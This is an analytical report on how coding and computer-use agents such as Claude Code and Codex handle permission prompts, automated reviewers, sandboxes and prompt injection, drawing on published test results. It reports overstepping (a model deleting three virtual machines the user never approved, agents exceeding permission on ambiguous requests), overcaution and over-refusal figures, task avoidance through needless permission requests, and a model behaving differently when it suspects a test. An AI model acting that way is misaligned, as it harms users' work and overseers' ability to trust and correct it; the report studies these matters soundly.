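The change mattered most to people who had never chosen a mode and had been approving commands themselves. Soon after launch, Anthropic had called the reviewer a substantial improvement for people who used bypass mode, but "arguably a regression" for those who carefully approved every action. It said at the time that auto mode was meant for bypass users and for tasks where careful approval wasn't worth the trouble.

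The August default extended to everyone else who hadn't chosen otherwise, whether or not they were careful. Anthropic justified this by arguing that few users were that careful, citing usage data and a controlled experiment.

Anthropic also changed its advice on auto mode. In March, it recommended using the mode in isolated environments. From August, auto mode ran by default on developers' own computers, and Anthropic advised them to review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Its isolation guide recommends a container, virtual machine or similar boundary for letting Claude work unattended in auto mode, but developers who accept the default don't have one unless they have set it up.

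Users who start in Manual mode can easily end up in auto mode. When Claude Code asks about a shell command, one of the answers approves the command and switches the rest of the session to auto mode. In plan mode, where the agent proposes its work before doing it, the usual first option for approving the plan also starts auto mode. A user who means to approve only one step may therefore put all the later steps in auto mode too.

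Auto mode stayed optional for enterprise customers in August to give administrators time to review the change. Anthropic said it planned to make auto mode their default within the coming month and would notify administrators first, but the change took a little longer. Anthropic extended the default on 25 September to people who used Claude Code through outside cloud providers or had turned off usage reporting, and on 28 September to interactive sessions on every plan and provider. Enterprise users who had set no mode therefore got auto mode by default about six weeks after most users on other plans.

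Administrators can still choose another default or turn auto mode off. For organisations with Anthropic's HIPAA configuration, named after the American health privacy law, sessions start in Manual mode instead, although users can switch.

Anthropic then reversed one part of the expansion. On 29 September, it made auto mode the default for some non-interactive runs, such as those started by a script. On 16 October, it changed the default for these runs back to Manual mode. In Manual mode with no user present, Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless an allow rule or the developer's own program approves it. Anthropic gave no reason in the release notes.

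On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps the following week, again on the Pro, Max and Team plans. It did not list the apps. It said it would email enterprise administrators before changing the default for their organisations, and as of mid-November it had not announced that change.

Anthropic had designed Claude Code's permission prompts for programmers, but the October decision affected users of its other apps, many of whom are probably not programmers. Their approvals may have offered less protection to begin with, which would strengthen the case for the reviewer. But these users may also be slower to notice when an agent has done something wrong. Anthropic said it had used its findings from Claude Code to strengthen auto mode in all its products, but it published data only for Claude Code.

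A later change removed prompts even for some users who had asked for them. In October, Anthropic introduced mods, which are add-ons that can change how Claude Code behaves and that Claude can write. Since 9 November, mods written by Claude have turned on without the user's approval in auto mode and bypass mode. Anthropic says no permission prompt appears when a mod uses a tool, even if the user has a rule to always ask about that tool. Deny rules and company policies still apply, so a user who wants to be sure a mod won't take an action now has to forbid that action outright.

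### Codex and Auto-review

OpenAI's Codex relies mainly on its sandbox and requires the user's approval when a task has to go outside it. The user can approve the action once or allow that type of action for the rest of the session. Codex therefore had fewer approval prompts to remove than Claude Code, which in its default mode required approval for each command, wherever the command ran.

Full Access, the bypass mode in Codex, removes the sandbox as well as the permission prompts. Under a setting that only stops Codex from asking for permission, the agent still has to work within the sandbox or give up. With Full Access, it can change any file the user can change and send data to any website.

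In April 2026, OpenAI added Auto-review, an optional feature in which a separate agent reviews Codex's requests to leave the sandbox. For example, if Codex is repairing a program and needs a library from a website that the sandbox blocks, it still has to submit a request. The reviewing agent then decides whether to allow the download and explains why.

If the reviewer approves, Codex downloads the library. The sandbox still limits which files and network addresses it can reach afterwards. If the reviewer refuses, Codex has to find a substantially safer way or stop and ask the user. OpenAI also tells Codex not to pursue the same result indirectly.

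In *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*, OpenAI (2026) says the reviewer can approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones if the user has given enough authorisation. Unlike Anthropic's reviewer, it sees the messages the agent has shown the user and the results of earlier commands. It doesn't see the agent's hidden reasoning.

Codex interrupts its work if, within a single turn, the reviewer refuses three actions in a row or ten of the last fifty it reviewed. The user can also select one refused action and ask for another attempt. The reviewer then reconsiders it in light of the user's approval, but can still refuse if OpenAI's or the company's policy doesn't allow users to override that kind of block.

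Auto-review can also decide whether Codex may visit a new website in its browser. But the user must still approve access before Codex can operate another application through the screen, such as a spreadsheet program.

The two companies' reviewers protect against different things. Suppose an agent runs a project script with a bug that makes it try to delete a folder of family photographs elsewhere on the computer. In the Codex sandbox, the script can start without review, but the operating system blocks the deletion. In Claude Code's auto mode without a sandbox, the reviewer examines the command before it runs, but if the reviewer misses the bug, the script may delete the photographs.

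Claude Code users can get both kinds of protection by also turning on its sandbox. Commands in the sandbox have no network access by default, so the agent has to list the sites a command needs. The reviewer checks the command and the sites together, and its approval lets only that command reach those sites.

In May 2026, OpenAI published the Codex settings its own staff use, which turn on Auto-review and require Codex to stay in the sandbox. Employees can't override the sandbox requirement, so they can't use Full Access. The settings also allow some websites, block others such as the text-sharing site Pastebin, and require approval for unfamiliar ones. A few common commands that only read information can run outside the sandbox without approval.

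These exceptions affect how many requests the reviewer receives. If too many routine ones reach it, OpenAI recommends adding specific folders to the sandbox or allowing specific commands.

### Other coding tools

Other companies offer similar ways to turn off permission prompts. Users often call this YOLO mode, after "you only live once". According to *YOLO Mode*, an article by the container software company Docker, the mode appeared first in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and then in Claude Code. By 2026, most coding agents had it.

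Cursor users turn on "auto-run" in the settings. In Google's Gemini CLI, users can start the program with `--yolo` or press Ctrl+Y during a session. GitHub's Copilot CLI uses `--allow-all` or its alias, `--yolo`.

Some of these modes are easier than others to turn on by accident or mid-task. A Gemini user can stop the prompts mid-task with one key combination. A Claude Code user who didn't enable bypass mode at the start of a session has to begin a new one to get it.

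Docker oversimplifies, at least for Codex, when it says that coding agents' "no prompts" options have different names but the same behaviour. Docker itself lists two settings for Codex, `--full-auto` and `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox`, and only the second removes the sandbox. Someone who switches tools and looks for the familiar "no prompts" option could lose the sandbox without realising it. Docker mainly advises choosing a setting based on where the agent runs. The company has a commercial interest in containers, but Anthropic gives much the same advice about its own bypass mode.

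## What developers' tests of confirmations and refusals showed

When OpenAI released its computer-use agents, it published test results in their system cards. It measured how often each agent asked for confirmation when it should have, refused tasks OpenAI had prohibited, and resisted prompt injection. OpenAI wrote or chose most of the test tasks, so the scores depend partly on how well it predicted what users would ask for and what attackers would try.

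### How many of Operator's mistakes a confirmation could catch

Before adding any safeguards, OpenAI gave Operator's model 100 tasks of the kind it expected from users, such as shopping and managing email. The model made 13 mistakes. Eight were minor, and the user could undo them within a few minutes. The other five were hard to reverse or possibly severe: the model sent an email to the wrong person, ordered the wrong item from a food delivery service, set a medication reminder for the wrong date, and twice removed labels from a whole batch of emails.

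OpenAI then trained the model to ask before risky actions and tested it on 607 tasks in 20 categories. Operator asked in 92% of the cases that needed a confirmation, a share known as its confirmation recall.

Recall measures how often an agent asked for confirmation when it should have, so it does not count needless requests. An agent that asked before every click would score 100%, but its users would soon stop reading the requests. OpenAI did not publish a figure for how often Operator asked needlessly.

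OpenAI said confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%. If that means they prevented 90% of the 13 mistakes per 100 tasks, 1.3 would remain. If they also prevented 90% of the five serious mistakes, 0.5 would remain, or one in 200 tasks. Someone who gave Operator ten tasks a week would then encounter a mistake about every eight weeks, and a serious one about every 20 weeks.

OpenAI did not explain how it arrived at 90%. The figure is close to the 92% recall, so OpenAI probably assumed that users notice the mistake whenever the agent asks for confirmation. But people sometimes approve dangerous requests. If users noticed only half the mistakes when asked, confirmations would prevent about 45% of the 13 mistakes, leaving about 7.

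Some mistakes are also easier to notice than others. If Operator has addressed an email to the wrong person, the user can see the name in the draft. If it asks whether to remove the labels from several hundred emails, the user would have to check every email to find the ones that should keep their labels.

The starting figure is also uncertain. With 13 mistakes in 100 tasks, the true rate could plausibly be from about 8% to 21%, even if the tasks were typical of what people later asked Operator to do.

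### Confirmations and refusals in Operator's successors

To test Operator's proactive refusals, OpenAI used artificially generated requests for high-risk tasks, and Operator declined 94% of them.

In July 2025, OpenAI published scores for ChatGPT agent alongside those for both versions of Operator. Higher is better in every row.

| Share of test cases in which the agent | Operator (GPT-4o) | Operator (o3) | ChatGPT agent |
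|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for a confirmation when it should have | 90.8% | 92.1% | 91.0% |
| Declined a high-stakes financial task | 92% | 98% | 89% |
| Ignored irrelevant instructions on a web page | 82% | 89% | 95% |
| Resisted theft of data already in the conversation | 75% | 80% | 78% |
| Resisted theft of data it would have had to fetch | 58% | 75% | 67% |

ChatGPT agent failed to decline 11% of the high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers, compared with 2% for the o3 version of Operator. OpenAI had kept the rule that the agent should decline these tasks, and it did not explain why the new agent followed the rule less reliably.

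A confirmation might still have caught some of these transfers. In a separate OpenAI test, ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation every time before completing a financial transaction or changing who could access a document, and 99.9% of the time before sending a high-stakes message. But we can't simply combine these scores with the refusal score, because the agent may behave differently on a task it should have declined.

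The three agents had nearly the same overall confirmation recall. OpenAI said that ChatGPT agent's true rate was higher than the measured 91.0% because many of the apparent failures were false negatives, which seems to mean that the test marked correct behaviour as wrong. If so, we can learn very little from a difference of one percentage point between agents.

A refusal score also doesn't show whether OpenAI could safely end the refusal. An agent that declines 98% of bank transfers might be excellent at making them or might regularly pay the wrong person. To find out, OpenAI would have to let the agent make transfers between test accounts and count the errors. It published no such test with either agent.

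For some risks, OpenAI relied on a few manual checks. ChatGPT agent passed all eight tests of whether it would share sensitive data by mistake. It also declined all ten requests to make decisions about matters such as housing, jobs or credit based on highly sensitive personal data. These samples are small, though. An agent that failed a quarter of the time would still pass all eight data-sharing tests about one time in ten.

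Agents can also refuse harmless requests. The original Operator refused 45% of those in a standard chat test, compared with 10% for GPT-4o, the model it was based on. OpenAI reported that moving Operator to o3 reduced needless refusals in agent tests from 30% to 13%, while refusals of illicit activities rose from 97% to 100%. Users could therefore get more done without OpenAI dropping any of its rules.

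### Why the same model's score changes between system cards

In a May 2025 system card, OpenAI said it had rerun the confirmation test from January and reported scores of 94% for the o3 version of Operator and 92% for the original. The July scores were lower, at 92.1% and 90.8%.

OpenAI did not explain the difference in July. It may have changed the tasks, the marking or the models, and a model can also behave differently from one run of a test to the next. In its 2026 system cards, OpenAI says it takes comparison scores from the latest versions of older models, so these scores may differ slightly from those at launch.

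The original Operator's refusal score also went from 94% in January to 92% in July, but the two tests were probably different. The January test covered banking and high-stakes decisions, while the July test covered only financial tasks.

Some later differences are much larger. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1 resisted 78% of prompt injections hidden in data from connected apps. Seven weeks later, it reported 65% for the same model on a test with the same name. OpenAI may have made the test harder, so the lower score does not necessarily mean that GPT-5.1 had become easier to attack. Comparing models within one card is safer than comparing scores from different cards.

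### Prompt injection

OpenAI tested Operator on 31 prompt injection scenarios to which older versions of the model had been vulnerable. The injections succeeded in 62% of the scenarios when the model had no protection, 47% when warnings were added to its instructions, and 23% with the final version. OpenAI reviewed the scenarios in which injections still succeeded against the final version and considered only one truly concerning.

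The separate monitoring model caught that one. OpenAI also tested the monitor on 77 attacks from red-teaming sessions, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. The monitor caught 76 of them and raised false alarms on 46 of 13,704 ordinary screens.

After one red-teaming session produced new attacks, OpenAI raised the monitor's detection rate from 79% to 99% in a day. But the 79% rate is probably a better guide to how well the monitor would detect attacks that OpenAI had not yet seen.

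With the change to o3, Operator's failure rate on the 31 scenarios fell from 23% to 20%, a difference of about one scenario.

ChatGPT agent did better than both versions of Operator at ignoring irrelevant instructions on web pages, but worse than the o3 version at resisting data theft. OpenAI tested two kinds of data theft. In the simpler kind, the attacker wants data already in the conversation, such as an email the agent has just read. In the other, the agent must first find the data, for example by searching the mailbox for a password. ChatGPT agent fell for a third of these attacks, compared with a quarter for the o3 version.

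OpenAI had tested the model without the monitors and other safeguards, which might have stopped some of these thefts. Still, ChatGPT agent could reach more of the user's data than Operator and had become worse at resisting attacks that exploit this access.

Later models' scores look much better, but some of the tests were easier than they appear. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 resisted 99.8% of attacks through connected apps and 97.8% of attacks through other tools. OpenAI drew the test attacks from the same data it used for training, and acknowledged that the results didn't show how the model would handle new attacks.

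OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports results on a set of stronger attacks hidden in search results and other tools' output. GPT-5.4 resisted 69.7% of these attacks, while GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three new models, resisted 91.0%.

By September 2026, OpenAI had retired both tests because recent models did too well on them. It was instead testing models with an automated attacker that it had also used to train them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra resisted 99.79% of this attacker's hidden instructions, compared with 96.23% for the previous model.

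Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, gave OpenAI a more independent result. It used 1,810 of its own attacks on agents that write code, use tools or operate a computer. With 15 attempts at each scenario, the estimated chance that at least one would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Attackers can often try more than once, for example by sending several emails, so this figure may be more useful than the failure rate for a single attempt.

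OpenAI also tested its always-on dots, which run on Astra. In one test, OpenAI sent them 16,600 malicious emails mixed in with about twice as many ordinary ones, and none of the attacks succeeded.

Human attackers had more success. OpenAI said that in early testing they found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information and asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed the confirmation policy and repeated some of the scenarios, including ones where the user had told the dot never to ask for permission. The changes worked in those scenarios, but OpenAI was still working on known weaknesses when it released dots. It considered the release appropriate because the attacks usually took a lot of preparation and were often hard to repeat.

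### Confirmation scores since GPT-5.4

OpenAI revised its confirmation test for GPT-5.4. It reported that GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 each scored 100% for financial transactions, 100% for high-stakes messages and 94% for a general category on the revised test.

Later models did about as well. OpenAI reported 100%, 98% and 94% for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and 98%, 99% and 93% for GPT-5.6 Sol in July. The small changes may be due to chance, and they don't suggest that agents became more reliable at asking for confirmation during this period.

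A score of 98% for financial transactions means that the agent failed to ask for confirmation in about one test case in fifty. OpenAI did not report separate scores for stricter or looser policies written by developers, so a hospital that wants the agent to ask before accepting a substitute product can't tell from these figures how often the agent would follow that rule.

Meanwhile, OpenAI had begun to treat unnecessary questions as a fault. When it tested whether a monitor could spot bad behaviour from a model's written reasoning, one kind of bad behaviour was avoiding a task by asking for unnecessary permission. But a developer that trains an agent to ask less also has to check that it still asks when it should.

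### Avoiding destructive actions

An agent can also destroy someone's work without taking any step it recognises as risky. Suppose a developer edits a settings file while a coding agent is changing other files in the same project. If the developer tells the agent to undo its changes, it may restore the whole project to an earlier version and erase the developer's edit.

OpenAI separately tests how well agents avoid such damage. GPT-5.4 scored 86%, close to the 88% for GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier coding model. OpenAI also reported results from a harder test with long tasks, in which the model had to undo its own changes without losing the user's work. GPT-5.4 nearly always asked before a purchase, but on this test it preserved the user's work only 53% of the time and fully undid its own changes only 18% of the time.

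GPT-5.5 did better. It scored 90% on the first test. On the harder one, OpenAI found that it preserved the user's work 57% of the time and fully undid its own changes 52% of the time.

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI stopped relying on extra instructions to be careful and said it had trained the model to avoid overwriting people's work while acting more independently. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83% at avoiding damage, compared with 88% for GPT-5.5 in the same card. OpenAI also found that both models had a 44% success rate at finishing a difficult task without overwriting anything they shouldn't.

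OpenAI found more serious problems when its own staff used GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, a user had approved deleting three virtual machines. The model couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and deleted working files. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work might be gone.

OpenAI estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol took actions of this severity rarely, but more often than GPT-5.5. It advised users to supervise the model when it works as a coding agent, particularly on long tasks. OpenAI published this advice the same day it launched ChatGPT Work, its agent for longer tasks.

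### Tests with and without a confirmation policy

OpenAI published a test for GPT-6 Astra that measured what agents did as well as whether they asked for confirmation. The test placed agents in realistic workplace applications, where ambiguous instructions and similar-looking files made mistakes easy, but every task had a safe solution. OpenAI ran the test once without its written confirmation policy and once with it, which is the default for users. Lower numbers are better in this table.

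| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any type | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Sensitive data sent out | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

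The policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's unauthorised transactions by about 80% and its unintended outcomes overall by more than half. Even with the policy, the rate of unauthorised transactions was 7.4%, although the same model had scored 98% for financial transactions in the confirmation test. The tasks used to test the policy were deliberately difficult, and a model that reliably requests confirmation before an obvious purchase may fail to identify a less obvious step that also spends the user's money.

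Astra did better without the policy than GPT-5.6 Sol did with it, which supports the argument that better models may need to ask fewer questions. Removing the policy from Astra raised its overall rate from 3.0% to 3.4%, a difference that may be due to chance. The increase for unauthorised transactions was larger, from 4.3% to 6.8%. On these figures, OpenAI would have a better case for asking less often about other actions than about payments.

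Even this test doesn't show what would happen if OpenAI removed confirmations altogether. OpenAI had trained Astra to be careful with consequential actions, so the model may still have asked for confirmation without the written policy. OpenAI also didn't say who answered the agents' questions in the test. If it counted every question as a safe outcome, it again assumed that the user would notice the problem.

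The size of Astra's improvement also depends on the figures used. In its launch announcement, OpenAI said Astra produced unintended outcomes 89% less often than GPT-5.6 Sol in tests during training. The rates in the system card work out to 82% less often without the policy and about 63% with it. The 63% figure is closest to what users would get, because the policy applies by default.

Astra may also behave better when it recognises a test. In a simulation based on coding tasks from OpenAI's staff, Astra's written reasoning contained signs that it suspected a test in 8.8% of runs, compared with 2.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI listed this among the limitations of its alignment tests.

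When an agent keeps working for days, permission for one task may not extend to the next. OpenAI tested how dots handled this by giving them a series of related tasks and changing what they were allowed to do, often without telling them directly. One possible violation was carrying information from one task into another where it didn't belong. OpenAI found no severe violations, but it found moderate ones in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten.

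## Experiments comparing human approval with automatic review

In August 2026, Anthropic published a direct comparison of users' and an automatic reviewer's miss rates on the same actions. Before that, Anthropic, OpenAI and outside researchers had tested only automatic reviewers.

### Tests of the reviewers alone

When Anthropic released auto mode in March 2026, it published results from three sets of actions. The first contained 52 dangerous actions that Claude Code had attempted while working for Anthropic's own staff, each time going further than the user wanted while trying to help. The automatic reviewer let through 17% of them, or about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

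These actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they are realistic, but the set leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. We also can't use it to judge whether people would have done better, because some of the actions are in the set only because a person stopped them.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the automatic reviewer identified the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed code change), and the reviewer might treat this as permission to overwrite the shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

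The second set contained 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, many of them disguised, and the reviewer missed 5.7%. The third contained 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, and the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4%.

Anthropic could have lowered the miss rate by using only the reviewer's quick first step, which missed 6.6% of the overeager actions and 1.8% of the leaks. But that step alone would have blocked about 850 of the 10,000 ordinary actions instead of 40.

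A month later, OpenAI published its results in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). Auto-review denied 90.3% of artificial overeager actions, which covered unintended data transfers, weakened security settings and irreversible operations. It also denied 99.3% of the actions in three categories of prompt injection attack. That rate fell to 90.2% when OpenAI included other categories, such as deleting or tampering with data, although the researchers thought most of the additional actions it missed weren't serious enough to deny.

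To check for needless refusals, OpenAI gave Auto-review a sample of requests that its staff had approved, and Auto-review approved 99.1% of them. This figure is the rate of agreement with human approvals, so it would be a poor measure of accuracy if staff had approved some requests without reading them.

We can't tell from the miss rates, 9.7% for OpenAI's reviewer and 17% for Anthropic's, which reviewer is better. OpenAI used artificial cases, while Anthropic's 52 were real. The reviewers also check different actions. Auto-review checks only requests to leave the sandbox, so any damage Codex does to files inside the project folder never counts as a miss. OpenAI's 9.7% also falls within the range of plausible values for Anthropic's reviewer.

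Outside researchers found a much higher miss rate when they deliberately made the user's requests ambiguous. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests to delete old branches, cancel jobs, restart services or remove stored files. In one, the user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system that also holds similarly named jobs the agent should leave alone.

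The agent attempted 142 actions that went beyond the user's permission, and auto mode let 115 of them through (81.0%). Of those 115, 51 were edits to project files, which auto mode doesn't send to the reviewer. The reviewer checked the other 91 attempted actions and allowed 64 of them (70.3%). It also blocked 22 of the 69 permitted actions.

Ji and colleagues warn against comparing these rates with Anthropic's 17%, because their test deliberately puts permitted and forbidden targets side by side. The test may also exaggerate the importance of file edits. It kept records of jobs and stored objects in the project folder, so the agent could "delete" an object by editing a list. In a real company, the list would often be on another system, and the agent would need a command to change it. The 70.3% rate doesn't depend on file edits, though, and it suggests that the reviewer is weak at deciding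 which items a vague request covers.

Another weakness is that a command's text may not show what the command will do. For example, `make clean` runs instructions stored in the project, which might delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command runs a tool that destroys files. The agent caused harm in 62.7% of them with auto mode and 71.6% with no approval. On a broader set of 682 tasks, the figures were 14.8% and 19.7%.

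These results are better evidence about auto mode's design than about the product people use, because Wu and colleagues ran the reviewer on a small OpenAI model instead of Anthropic's and used a different program to test the agent acting without approval. They left out Auto-review because it doesn't check actions inside the sandbox, where most of the harm in their tasks happens.

A person would have the same difficulty as auto mode, because the permission prompt shows only the harmless-looking command. To find the danger, the person would have to read the tool's code, which is impossible for some tools because they contain only machine code. Wu and colleagues instead ran each command in an isolated copy of the project and showed the reviewer what had changed. In Claude Code, this cut the harm rate on the 102 tasks from 62.7% to 6.9%.

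### The study of 1,053 testers

For the comparison with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

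The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and that testers stopped six that auto mode allowed.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

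Requiring approval from both auto mode and the human tester would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), only slightly more than the 89.0% stopped by auto mode alone.

Testers stopped about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only six (5%) of the 116 it missed. If testers and auto mode had made mistakes independently, we would expect testers to have stopped about 16 of those 116. They may have stopped fewer because some commands were harder for both to recognise as dangerous.

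Auto mode's miss rate in this study was 11%, lower than the 17% from March. We can't conclude that it had improved, because these commands were clearly dangerous, while judging many of the earlier ones required knowing what the user had meant. Anthropic reported no new result for the 52 commands from March.

People stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the figures compare different people. Anthropic did not say whether the vendor randomized when each tester saw the command. If it didn't, the late group might have contained more people who clicked through prompts quickly from the start.

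Fatigue during the session also explains only a small part of the result. If testers had kept stopping commands at their early rate of 17% throughout, they would have stopped about 180 instead of 143. Even near the start, about five in six approved the dangerous command. They may have formed a habit of approving prompts in earlier work, failed to understand the command, or assumed nothing bad could happen in a test environment.

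### Whether people would do better on their own projects

The last possibility is a serious problem for the study, because the testers were working on code that wasn't theirs and had nothing to lose. A tester might have read a command to delete every file, thought that the files didn't matter, and approved it. This would have counted as a miss, even though the same person might have refused the command on a work computer. But knowing that they were being evaluated may have made some testers more careful than usual.

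Developers also know things about their own projects that a hired tester doesn't. If an agent wants to cancel a job on a shared system, its user may recognise that the job belongs to a colleague. Testers could recognise the danger of the study's commands without such knowledge, so the study left out the cases where a human reviewer probably has the greatest advantage. Ji and colleagues found auto mode weakest in these same cases.

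It is also unclear how well the testers could read commands. Anthropic called them "professional testers" but labelled them "developers" in the caption on its chart, which Willison reproduced.

Anthropic commissioned the study and had a commercial interest in the result. It did not publish the commands or say how many different ones there were. If the vendor used only a few, the study would still show how 1,053 people responded, but it would be much weaker evidence about auto mode, which would probably produce similar decisions each time it reviewed the same command. Anthropic also did not report how many harmless commands the testers or auto mode refused in the study.

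Still, these problems would have to be very large to reverse the result. People would need to stop more than six times as many dangerous commands to match auto mode. If working on their own code led them to stop four times as many, they would stop about 54%, well below auto mode's 89%. Auto mode seems likely to be better than most people at catching obviously dangerous commands, though the study probably overstates the difference.

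Anthropic also examined sessions of real work, where people did have something to lose. The sessions were from May and June 2026, had been flagged for review by Anthropic's safety systems, and came only from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how harmful each session was and whether the user had asked for the harmful action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting data from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

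This comparison covers only flagged sessions, so the difference in rates may not reflect a difference in harm. If each mode produced 24 seriously harmful sessions, but the safety systems flagged 1,000 auto mode sessions and only 380 manual ones, the rates would be 2.4% and 6.3%, exactly as reported. Users also chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing different work.

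All these figures measure how reviewers perform when nobody is trying to fool them, or when the only tricks used are ones the test's designers thought of. Red-teamers have got harmful actions past both companies' reviewers. However, Anthropic strengthened auto mode in response to tests by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, and auto mode's miss rate on Apollo's artificial attacks then fell from 12% to 7%.

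### From careful reviewers to average users

In March, Anthropic said that whether a 17% miss rate was acceptable depended on the alternative, so it called auto mode "arguably a regression" for careful reviewers. In August, when it made auto mode the default, Anthropic instead asked whether it was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts".

Anthropic argued for this standard on the grounds that permission prompts protect only the people who read them. It cited its own usage data, in which users approved 97% of prompts, and said that many had weakened their protections with broad allow rules or bypass mode. A default is for people who haven't chosen a mode, so its effect depends on how those people behave. Comparing auto mode with an ideal reviewer would make manual approval look safer than it is in practice.

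This is a reasonable way to choose a default if the aim is to minimize total harm, but some users may be safer with the old default even if the average user is not. Suppose one user in ten reads prompts carefully and stops 95% of dangerous commands, while the other nine stop only 5%. Together they stop 14%, close to the rate in Anthropic's study. If everyone switches to auto mode and it stops 89%, the number of dangerous commands that get through falls from 86 in every 100 to 11 overall, but rises from 5 to 11 for the careful users.

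Anthropic's March warning and its August claim could therefore both be true. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so we can't determine from the study how many reviewers are careful or how well careful reviewers do. A tester who stopped the command may have been careful throughout, or may just have been paying attention at that moment.

Careful reviewers may be rarer than they seem. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who used coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking at it closely. A developer can read every line of the finished code and still miss a command that sent a password to another server, because the command does not appear in the code.

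In the survey, developers who were aware of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, were more likely to approve actions without close review. This doesn't show that learning about incidents makes people careless, because people who use agents heavily may both hear about more problems and see more prompts. The survey also relied on self-reports, and the researchers did not try to recruit a representative sample.

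How carefully the same person reviews an agent's actions can also vary. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. How closely participants checked an agent depended on the importance of the task, the possible consequences, their trust in the agent and how much time they had. A developer might approve everything while building a prototype and read every command while repairing a customer database. Auto mode could be safer than that developer's own review in the first case and riskier in the second. This fits Anthropic's advice that people should still review high-stakes changes themselves.

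### Habituation and the design of the question

Approval fatigue is a form of habituation. Salerno and colleagues cite evidence of habituation from studies of security warnings, as well as studies in which Android users paid limited attention to permission requests and often didn't understand them. Given this research, Anthropic's finding that testers did worse later in a session is not surprising.

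The same research found that a warning's appearance affects how people respond to it. Anthropic's testers might have missed fewer commands if the prompts had been clearer, for example by stating that a command would delete the whole project. The comparison with auto mode tested people with only one kind of prompt, so it doesn't show how well they could do with a better one.

No independent team appears to have repeated Anthropic's study as of November 2026. In the closest experiment, Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, calendar and travel tasks. The agent proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.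 Yan registered the analysis plan in advance.

One group had to approve or block each of the 18 actions, and blocked 59.6% of the seven unrequested ones. In a second group, a model reviewed the actions first and passed only ten to the user, including all seven unrequested ones. Users in this group blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions. Having fewer actions to review did not make people more careful, at least in such a short session.

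If the model had refused the ten actions itself, it would have stopped every action the user hadn't asked for, but also three of the eleven necessary ones. Claude Code's auto mode works more like this than like Yan's version. Whether a reviewer asks the user or refuses the action may therefore matter as much as how well it detects danger.

A third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. Users could allow or forbid each kind of action, or ask to be consulted. They chose to be consulted in 114 of 140 rules, and when the agent consulted them about unrequested actions, they approved two thirds. Overall, this group blocked only about 40% of unrequested actions. The result is less certain than those for the other groups because Yan added people to this group after random assignment had ended.

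People in Yan's first group stopped unrequested actions more than four times as often as Anthropic's testers stopped dangerous commands. The two figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that how often people miss a bad action depends heavily on the situation. Yan's participants saw only 18 actions, each described in plain words. They also had less reason to refuse some of them. In the first group, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which the task didn't require but many travellers would welcome. The group blocked about 68% of the other unrequested actions.

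*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people supervised agents. They kept checking the agents' work by running tests and looking at the output, but often failed to run the check that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found far more defects on some than on others. A user's confidence in having checked an agent properly may therefore be a poor guide to whether the work is safe.

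### The prompt injection comparison

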